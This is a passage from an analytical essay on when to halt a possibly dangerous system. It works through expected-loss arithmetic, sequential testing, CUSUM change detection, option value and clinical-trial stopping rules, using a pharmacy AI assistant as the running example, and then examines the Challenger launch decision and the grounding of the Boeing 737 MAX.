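Now suppose the harm grows while the company looks for proof. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a halt costs 2 units a day. If the danger is real, it does 5 units of harm on the first day and twice as much each day after that. After n days the company will know for certain, and will halt or carry on accordingly.

By then, a company that halted at once has lost 2n units. A company that waited has suffered 5 × (2^n − 1) units of harm if the danger was real, and a tenth of that on average. The last column of the table shows the harm from waiting if it doubles every two days instead.

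| Days until confirmation | Halting at once | Waiting, harm doubles daily | Waiting, harm doubles every two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 15.5 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 14 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 127.5 | 18.1 |

If the harm doubles daily, waiting is better when confirmation takes three or four days, but halting is better when it takes five. If the harm doubles every two days, waiting is better even when confirmation takes five or seven days. Two managers could therefore agree on the probability of harm, the losses from a halt, the first day's harm and when confirmation will arrive, yet reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how fast the harm grows.

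The C/L rule still applies, with C = 2n and L = 5 × (2^n − 1), where n is the number of days confirmation takes. With daily doubling, the probability of danger needed to justify a halt falls as confirmation takes longer, from 17% at three days to 10.7% at four and 6.5% at five.

Underestimating how fast a harm is growing leads to a larger average loss than overestimating it, especially when confirmation takes longer. If confirmation takes five days, a company that waits because it underestimates the speed loses 5.5 units on average, and one that halts because it overestimates the speed loses 4.4. If confirmation takes seven days, the losses are 49.5 and 1.6 units. A manager who is unsure of the speed should therefore average the losses across the possible speeds, weighted by their probability, rather than plan for the most likely one. A 3% chance of daily doubling is enough to justify a halt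 at seven days, compared with 44% at five. People tend to underestimate fast growth, as the experiments on exponential series found, so the error that causes the larger loss is probably also the more common one.

The company could also start the halt later. On average, the danger does 0.5 units of harm on the first day and 1 on the second, less than the 2 units lost per day of halting. The two are equal on the third day, and after that the harm is greater. If proof takes five days, the plan with the lowest average loss, 7.5 units in total, is to continue for two days and then halt without waiting for proof.

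The example assumes that a halt stops all the harm immediately, that the doubling would otherwise continue, and that proof takes equally long either way. It also measures injured patients and lost income in the same units, which many people would refuse to accept. If a halt cut off new cases and lengthened the investigation from five days to eight, halting would lead to a loss of 16 units, slightly more than the 15.5 from waiting.

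*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines a general measure, the expected cost of delayed action, as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action at a later time, given the same beliefs about what is wrong. Vista-I, an earlier decision-support system, used a version of this measure to choose which information to display first. A company facing several faults could likewise deal first with the one for which an hour's delay would lose the most expected value.

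### Evidence that arrives a piece at a time

The worked example also assumes that the company learns nothing until the last day. In practice, evidence usually comes in gradually, and the company can stop collecting it once it has enough. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at a US government research group at Columbia University. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a problem they met there led Abraham Wald to develop a theory of when to stop collecting evidence. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald published what statisticians now call the sequential probability ratio test.

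Suppose the old version of the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 1 session per 1,000, and the company wants to know whether the update has raised the rate to 3 per 1,000. The pharmacists keep a running score, as in the drift-diffusion model. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher rate fits the evidence so far. A session with a dangerous answer is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A session without one is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.002.

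If the company accepts a 5% chance of halting wrongly and a 5% chance of continuing wrongly, it stops waiting and decides when the score passes plus or minus log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The evidence is then 19 times as likely at one incident rate as at the other. Three incidents are enough for a halt if they occur within about the first 175 sessions, and four are enough within about 725. If no incident occurs, the company can clear the update after about 1,470 sessions.

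By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 2,000 sessions on average if the update is faulty and 2,900 if it is fine. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 5,200. If pharmacists can grade 1,000 sessions a day, the company gets its answer in two or three days instead of five. In the worked example, cutting the time to confirmation from five days to three was enough to make waiting the right choice.

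Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever of the two incident rates is true. The proof assumes that observations are independent (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). If one pharmacy sends the same badly worded question forty times, the incidents are not independent, and the score will exaggerate the evidence. The proof also covers only the two incident rates in the test. If the true rate is about 1.8 per 1,000, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the company may need around 4,000 sessions to reach a verdict, with either verdict about equally likely.

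The company can choose unequal error rates. If it allows a 10% chance of a false halt but only a 1% chance of a missed one, the upper boundary falls to 2.29 and the lower one to −4.50. Three incidents within the first 500 sessions are enough for a halt, but clearing the update takes about 2,250 sessions without an incident.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a version of Wald's test with a prior probability for each hypothesis, a loss for each kind of error and a penalty for each observation. The best boundaries move closer together as the penalty for observations rises, and further apart as the losses from errors rise. This gives the hurried pharmacist some justification for deciding on less evidence, provided that the burden of each extra session outweighs the harm from the mistakes it would prevent.

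### Watching for a change

Wald's test assumes that the rate has been the same since the first session. But an assistant that works well for months may start to fail after a supplier changes a list of medicines. After 10,000 sessions at the normal rate, the score would be about −9, and a new fault would have to bring it back above zero before the test could detect the fault.

Page solved this problem in 1954 with a procedure called CUSUM (cumulative sum). The score changes as in Wald's test but never falls below zero, so a good record can't hide a new fault. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold b. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* points out that the procedure has no lower boundary at which it clears the system, so it runs until an alarm sounds.

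*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how the choice of threshold affects CUSUM. In its example, the average of a noisy signal rises after 500 observations, by too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect a real change sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

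No procedure can avoid this conflict. Normal data contain runs of bad luck that look like a change, and a threshold high enough to ignore them also takes longer to reach when the change is real. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how severe the conflict is. He judged each procedure by its average delay in the worst case, counting every possible moment for the change and every possible history before it. If α is the rate of false alarms per observation, then as α becomes small, the delay can't be much less than

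|log α| / D

where D is the average amount that one observation adds to the score after the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare, and Xie and colleagues note that later work proved a slightly modified version exactly optimal. They also call his measure pessimistic, because it assumes the least helpful history.

When the incident rate rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000 sessions, D is about 0.0013, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 1,800 sessions to the delay. The same cut adds about 6,000 sessions if the fault only doubles the rate, and about 160 if the fault raises it to 10 per 1,000. If pharmacists grade 1,000 sessions a day, 1,800 sessions take nearly two days. If the harm is doubling daily because more people are using the assistant, it will more than triple in that time.

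Many companies would probably choose a simpler rule, such as halting whenever more than ten complaints arrive in a day. This is a Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest batch of data. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it loses information by leaving out earlier data. Eight complaints a day for a month would never trigger a halt under this rule, but CUSUM would signal a change if the normal number were two or three a week.

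Complaints also influence each other, as when a customer's angry post prompts others to complain. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how Lai extended the theory in 1998 to observations that depend on earlier ones. CUSUM remains close to optimal under certain conditions, but the company needs a model of the dependence, and it is unlikely to have one when it has to decide.

### When one choice is irreversible

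A company that collects more evidence keeps its options open only if it can still change course when the evidence comes in. Economists studied this problem using the example of wild land. An owner who leaves a valley wild can still develop it later, but development is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this difference gives preservation an extra value if people expect to learn more about the valley's worth. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Henry reached a similar result the same year.

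Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision, because the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose publication brings 10 units of benefit if the model is harmless and 60 units of harm if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now is worth 9 − 6 = 3 units on average, so a developer who had to decide today would publish. Now suppose a month of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. The developer would then publish only if the model is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average. Waiting is much better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value.

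Dixit and Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory now rather than next year gives up the chance to learn from next year's prices. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how the two ideas are related, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has waited. In the example, waiting a month is worth 8.1 units, but waiting without learning anything and then publishing would be worth 2.1, so learning adds 6.0. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting compared with acting now, which is 8.1 − 3 = 5.1. The two values differ by the 0.9 units lost by delaying (3 − 2.1).

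These examples favour caution because the irreversible step is the risky one. But a halt can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that policies may require unrecoverable spending, such as on equipment with only one use, so either the damage or the cost of preventing it may be permanent.

Suppose withdrawing the assistant would make the national pharmacy chain cancel its contract permanently, a loss of 40 units. There is a 10% chance of a fault, which would do 500 units of harm if the company never halted. If the company had to make a final choice now, it should withdraw the assistant, since 40 is less than the expected harm of 0.1 × 500 = 50. But suppose it can wait three days for proof, during which a real fault would do 30 units of harm. It then loses the contract only if the fault is real, so the expected loss is 0.1 × (30 + 40) = 7. Waiting is again better, but this time it means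 leaving the assistant running. If a real fault did 400 units of harm in those three days instead of 30, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.1 × (400 + 40) = 44, and the company should withdraw the assistant at once.

The company therefore has reason to prefer a choice it can reverse later, as long as it expects to learn something and the harm in the meantime is small enough. A rollback is often both reversible and low in harm, because the company can restore the update on Saturday and customers still have an assistant until then. Destroying the model before the tests were finished would be harder to defend.

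### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers have more experience than most people in deciding whether to stop while evidence is still coming in. In a clinical trial, a committee independent of the researchers usually reviews the results several times before the planned end. It may stop the trial if the new treatment is clearly better, clearly harmful or unlikely to prove useful.

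Each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Under a common standard for a single test, a difference counts as real if its test statistic, the difference relative to expected random variation, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This gives a 5% chance of a false positive. Using that standard at each of five equally spaced looks raises the chance to about 14%. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) compares three sets of stricter cutoffs that keep the false-positive rate at or near 5%.

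| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). It makes stopping early very hard and leaves the final standard almost unchanged. DeMets and Lan give several reasons for being strict early: there are few events, chance may not yet have balanced the groups, and the first patients may differ from later ones. The first pharmacies to complain about an update may likewise differ from later ones.

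Whether a trial continues can depend on the choice of boundary. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using different boundaries. At the second look, the trial would have continued under O'Brien and Fleming's approach. Under Pocock's, it would have stopped because the new treatment seemed unlikely to prove better, even though the measured effect was almost the same in both analyses.

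Committees use judgment as well as the boundaries when deciding whether to stop a trial. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. At the sixth of seven planned looks, the statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The committee stopped the trial almost a year early, but only after a long discussion. It knew that the drug worked for three years, and that stopping would leave open whether patients should take it for five years.

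Committees also meet when they can, rather than at equal intervals. Lan and DeMets therefore developed the alpha spending function, which determines how much of the 5% chance of a false positive the committee may have used by each stage. This lets the committee take extra looks at the data at unplanned times. The method helped in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the committee ended with less than a tenth of the expected events because drugs meant to steady the heartbeat turned out to be harmful. So a strict boundary doesn't rule out an early stop if the harm is large enough.

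### Early stops exaggerate the effect

A stopping boundary limits how often a trial stops by mistake, but it doesn't make the measured effect accurate. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but didn't stop early. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the early-stopped ones would typically show a 43% reduction.

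The gap was largest in small trials. The ratio was 0.37 in trials with fewer than 200 outcome events and 0.88 in those with more than 500. Formal stopping rules didn't remove the gap. Bassler and colleagues recommended rules that require a large number of events before anyone considers stopping.

Several statisticians objected. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the comparison was bound to find a difference. Results vary by chance, and the trials with the luckiest results stop early, so the remaining trials look worse. In another letter, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early-stopped trials tend to overestimate the effect, but called the bias modest, said statisticians could correct it, and thought it a weak reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment. Bassler's group replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when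 they compared the early-stopped trials with all trials, including the early-stopped ones.

The dispute is mainly about how large the exaggeration is and what to do about it. Bassler and colleagues studied only trials that stopped for benefit, but say that conclusions about harm are just as vulnerable. In the pharmacy example, if three incidents in the first 175 sessions trigger a halt, the measured rate is about 17 per 1,000, although the true rate may be only 3. When the company investigates further, the danger will seem to shrink, and critics may call the halt an overreaction. The halt would still have been right if a rate of 3 per 1,000 was bad enough to justify it. The company should announce the halt without the rate, or at least correct the estimate before publishing it.

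### When nobody knows the probabilities

These methods all need numbers that the company may not have. Forecasters can check a 10% chance of icing against years of records, but a new kind of AI agent has no such history, and one careful expert may put the chance of serious harm at 1% while another puts it at 20%. Sequential tests require less prior knowledge, but somebody still has to choose which rates to compare and how many errors to accept.

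The company doesn't always need an exact probability. In the worked example with daily doubling and five days to confirmation, it only has to decide whether the probability is above 6.5%. With eight days, the threshold is 1.3%, and the two experts would very nearly agree. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* deals with a related problem by calculating the value of its forecasts without assuming a specific cost, so users can apply their own. But knowing the threshold doesn't help when the range of plausible probabilities extends well to both sides of it.

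Some people answer that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. This is the precautionary principle. In its weak versions, uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat doesn't justify doing nothing. The strong version, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains, isn't limited to such threats and reverses the burden of proof, so whoever creates a risk has to show that it is acceptable. The case for precaution rests partly on the harm that can occur while waiting for a complete explanation. America's *Laws of Fear*, a critical review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites scientists who attribute more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States to industrial toxins and want regulators to act before anyone fully understands how a pollutant does its damage.

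Sunstein (2003) replies in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version gives no guidance, because every course of action, including inaction, creates risks. If the pharmacy company has to prove that the assistant is safe before running it, it should also have to prove that withdrawing it is safe, since without the assistant some customers would get no warning that two of their medicines are dangerous together. Taken literally, the principle forbids both the update and the halt. Sunstein (2005) gives the example of genetically modified crops. Many Europeans conclude that the uncertainty justifies strict regulation, while many Americans conclude that it doesn't, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

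This is a good reply to the strong version, but it is much less effective against the weak ones, because someone who believes that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction can still count the risks of a halt. It also doesn't show that the risks on the two sides are equal. Withdrawing the assistant for three days and leaving a possible fault with blood thinners in place both endanger patients, but a pharmacist can answer questions about interactions by telephone during the withdrawal, while nobody can reverse a fatal bleed.

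A more precise form of precaution is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, waiting five days could lose 155 units and halting could lose at most 10, so the rule favours halting. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, it would favour halting even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, and a company that followed it would never release anything. To prevent this, its defenders usually limit it to plausible dangers, but then someone has to decide how likely a danger must be to count as plausible.

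## Continuing despite warnings in the Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX

Setting how likely a danger must be before anyone acts on it partly means deciding who bears the burden of proof. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 although engineers had advised against it the evening before, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the American regulator let the rest of the fleet keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. OpenAI also decided to continue when it chose not to stop an evaluation in June 2026, but public inquiries have documented the two older decisions in great detail.

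### The joint and its record

The shuttle took off with two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments in Utah. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to press into the gap within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in. The second ring was a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the accident to the seals of one joint in the right booster.

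NASA had expected no damage to the rings. When hot gas eroded some of them in flight, Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, worked out how much erosion they could accept. In March 1984 Marshall reported that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. It recommended flying with that margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which required someone to resolve or justify the problem before each flight, but he waived it for six flights in a row, according to the Rogers Commission.

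Some of Thiokol's engineers wanted faster action. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill a crew. In October, Robert Ebeling began a report on the effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!"

### The evening of 27 January 1986

NASA called off the launch on 27 January because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures of about 22°F (−6°C) overnight and 26°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah discussed the forecast at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time, nineteen hours before the scheduled launch.

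At 5:45 Thiokol told Marshall by telephone that it thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, thought it was only raising questions. They arranged a second call for the evening so that more people could see the data, which left Thiokol about three hours to prepare its charts. Some of the charts were still handwritten when the call began at 8:45.

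Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber rings, so the first one would move into the gap more slowly. He compared this to pushing a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. His main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F, the coldest so far. Afterwards, engineers had found jet-black grease between the two rings, so hot gas had got past the first one. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot there. Boisjoly answered that it had left much less, but when the others asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

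Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. The limit was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Nobody had calculated that the seals would work at 53°F and fail at 50°F, and they had performed badly on the 53°F flight. Lund later told investigators that the engineers didn't know how much lower they could go.

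This made the 53°F limit easy to attack. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Reinartz thought the motor was qualified for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later testified that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. The forecast was below both figures. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold.

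At about 10:30, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line. The private discussion lasted half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves.

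Thiokol's managers reasoned that the first O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second would hold if the first didn't. But NASA had officially classed the joint as having no backup seal since December 1982. At 11:00 p.m. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke.

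More than ten hours remained, but the officials who could still stop the launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, around midnight about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his level. At 9:00 a.m., senior managers discussed ice on the launch pad. Challenger took off at 11:38, two hours late.

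### From proving safety to proving danger

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to convince NASA that they weren't. Lund told the Rogers Commission that his team had come to think it had to prove the motor wouldn't work, and was unable to prove it. He said he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions under the two arrangements. Suppose one manager launches only if at least 95% sure that the seals will hold, and another cancels only if at least 95% sure that they will fail. If the chance of failure is 13%, the first manager cancels and the second launches. They disagree whenever the chance of failure is between 5% and 95%, and weak evidence usually leaves people in that range. McDonald described the data as inconclusive but heading in the wrong direction, which would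 have been enough to stop the launch under the usual arrangement.

The engineers also couldn't have proved that the joints would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints didn't fail the next morning. A "proof" that every joint would fail would therefore have been wrong, even though the shuttle was lost.

At the meeting on launch morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to fly because it couldn't predict where the ice would go at ignition. Aldrich noted that Rockwell hadn't insisted on a delay, and he went ahead with the launch. The Commission thought NASA appeared to be asking Rockwell, too, to prove that the launch was unsafe.

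Formally, Thiokol could have stopped the countdown by repeating its first answer, because Hardy would not launch over the company's objection. The pressure was therefore on Thiokol to change that answer. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

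### What the earlier flights implied

The people on the call compared launch temperatures only for the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Simonoff (1999) lists those temperatures as 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission also included the flights without damage.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
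|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, worked out what the record implied for a launch at 31°F, the estimated temperature of the joint. They fitted a logistic curve to 23 earlier flights, in which the logarithm of the odds that a given ring would suffer damage is

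5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

The curve gives each of the six primary O-rings about a 14% chance of damage at 60°F and an 82% chance at 31°F, so NASA should have expected about five damaged rings at 31°F. Earlier shuttles had landed safely with damaged rings, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated how often damage would cause both rings in a joint to fail. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to about 2%.

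On these figures, a delay would have avoided an 11% chance of disaster. By the rule that compares the cost of a halt with the loss it prevents, NASA should have waited unless waiting cost more than 11% of the value of the shuttle and its crew. A replacement shuttle later cost about $1.7 billion, and 11% of that is nearly $190 million, before counting any lives. Waiting a few days would almost certainly have cost less.

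The 13% estimate is much less certain than it looks. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, and *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls going down to 31°F an enormous extrapolation. Statisticians working after the accident also knew which part to examine, whereas NASA had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. But distrusting the extrapolation gave a manager no better reason to believe that the risk was low. Neither Thiokol nor NASA made even the simple comparison, though both could have done so in the months before the launch. NASA tended to dislike such calculations. "Statistics don't count for anything," said Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

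Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he observed that none plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, and he argued that a proper plot would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison and colleagues, 2002). They said that the engineers didn't have ring temperatures that night for most earlier flights, and that Tufte's own plot confused ring temperature with air temperature. They also said he had misunderstood the engineers' argument, which was about gas getting past the first ring rather than about damage in general.

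The reply is convincing about what could be done in three hours, but less so about the preceding year, when someone could have collected the temperatures. A better chart probably wouldn't have been enough to stop the launch either, since the managers already accepted that the cold might damage the first ring and launched because they trusted the second.

### Flawed decision or gradual acceptance

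The Commission and its best-known critic disagree about why experienced people accepted this risk. The Commission emphasised failures of communication and management before the launch. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission thought the senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

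It also described an organisation short of time. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. Technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. The main readiness review took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so nobody there could know that one of that shuttle's booster joints had eroded. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch.

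The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they originally expected as normal. The first eroded O-ring was a surprise. Engineers tested it, found a safety margin and declared it acceptable. After that, they judged each eroded ring against the last one instead of the original design. Each step was small, and the flights kept succeeding.

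Vaughan argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules throughout. The waivers that looked like evasions to outsiders were NASA's ordinary procedure for recording an accepted risk. The same rules weakened the engineers' case on the evening before the launch, because managers expected numbers to support a recommendation and Boisjoly had none.

The two accounts overlap. Feynman compared the reasoning at NASA to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. They differ more over what would have prevented the accident. Passing the engineers' warning to senior officials would probably have been enough if the Commission is right, but if Vaughan is, those officials might have heard it and agreed with Mulloy.

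Some evidence supports Vaughan's view. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the eroded rings, and concluded both that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The Commission relied partly on officials who testified after the accident that they would have stopped the launch, which is easy to believe in hindsight. But gradual acceptance can't easily explain why Thiokol gave one answer at 9:00 and the opposite at 11:00, when it had learned little in between except how its customer felt. Vaughan's explanation therefore fits the years before the launch better than the final evening.

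### The 737 MAX after the first crash

Boeing's decision was slower and, at first, easier to defend. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

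On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that moved the tailplane and landed safely.

This earlier flight suggested that a trained crew could handle the fault. Within ten days Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered them to add instructions to their manuals. Boeing started rewriting the software, and the aircraft kept flying. By then the danger was largely confirmed, but it was unclear whether written instructions would protect passengers until the new software was ready.

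In a document dated 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, a fleet of some 4,800 737 MAX aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within about ten seconds. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives later obtained the document and discussed it in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

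The fifteen projected crashes cover a period of 30 to 45 years. If they were spread evenly, the chance of another crash among the few hundred aircraft flying between the Lion Air accident and the following March would be roughly 1%. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the FAA concluded that the warning to pilots gave Boeing about ten months to make the change, and Boeing aimed to finish by April 2019.

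The fleet's own record pointed to a much higher risk. The MAX had crashed once in about 140 aircraft-years of service (one aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). At that rate, the roughly 110 aircraft-years flown before the next March would produce about 0.8 crashes, around 80 times the FAA's figure. A single accident is a poor basis for a rate, and the new instructions should have lowered it. But the FAA's figure depended heavily on its assumption that only one in a hundred crews facing the fault would fail. When it made the estimate, only two crews were known to have faced the fault in service, and one of them had crashed.

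Boeing had another reason to doubt the assumption. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee said Boeing had not told the FAA.

### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the tailplane motor, as the instructions required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

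| Date | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds its fleet, followed by Indonesia. The FAA declares the aircraft airworthy. |
| 12 March | The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore suspend flights. The FAA declines to. |
| 13 March | Canada grounds the aircraft in the morning and the United States in the afternoon. |

The regulators had much the same facts but required different levels of proof. China's regulator noted that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, and considered that similarity enough to ground the type. The head of the FAA said on 12 March that its review had found no systemic problem, and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding. This treated the aircraft as safe until somebody showed otherwise, as had happened at Thiokol. Canada's transport minister required more evidence than China but less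 than the FAA. He said that new satellite tracks of the flight were not conclusive but met his threshold for acting. The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing refined satellite data and a part from the wreckage, which showed that the tailplane had been set to push the nose down.

The FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying for the preceding four months is harder to defend than these three days of delay, which critics have treated as its worst failure. After two crashes in about 250 aircraft-years, the chance that one of the 72 American aircraft would crash in any three days was about half a percent. That is far too high for an airliner, but the wait was short and the satellite data were on their way. From November to March, the FAA accepted the risk for much longer, relying on an untested assumption about pilots.

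### The conditions for return

Boeing had hoped to finish the software by April 2019, but the American grounding lasted 20 months. Once Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe, reviewers looked well beyond the original fault. In June 2019 FAA pilots found a separate problem in the flight-control computer. Later that year Boeing identified wires to the tailplane that ran too close together.

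The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 and required several changes before any aircraft could carry passengers again:

- MCAS had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It could act only once per event, and never so strongly that pilots couldn't overcome it with the control column.
- Airlines had to install the software, separate the wires, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft.
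- Pilots had to follow revised emergency procedures and train in a simulator, which Boeing had originally worked to avoid.
- FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's own staff, had to approve each newly built aircraft.

Other regulators no longer accepted the FAA's findings without checking them. The European Union carried out its own review and allowed the MAX to fly again in January 2021. Chinese airlines, the first to stop, didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

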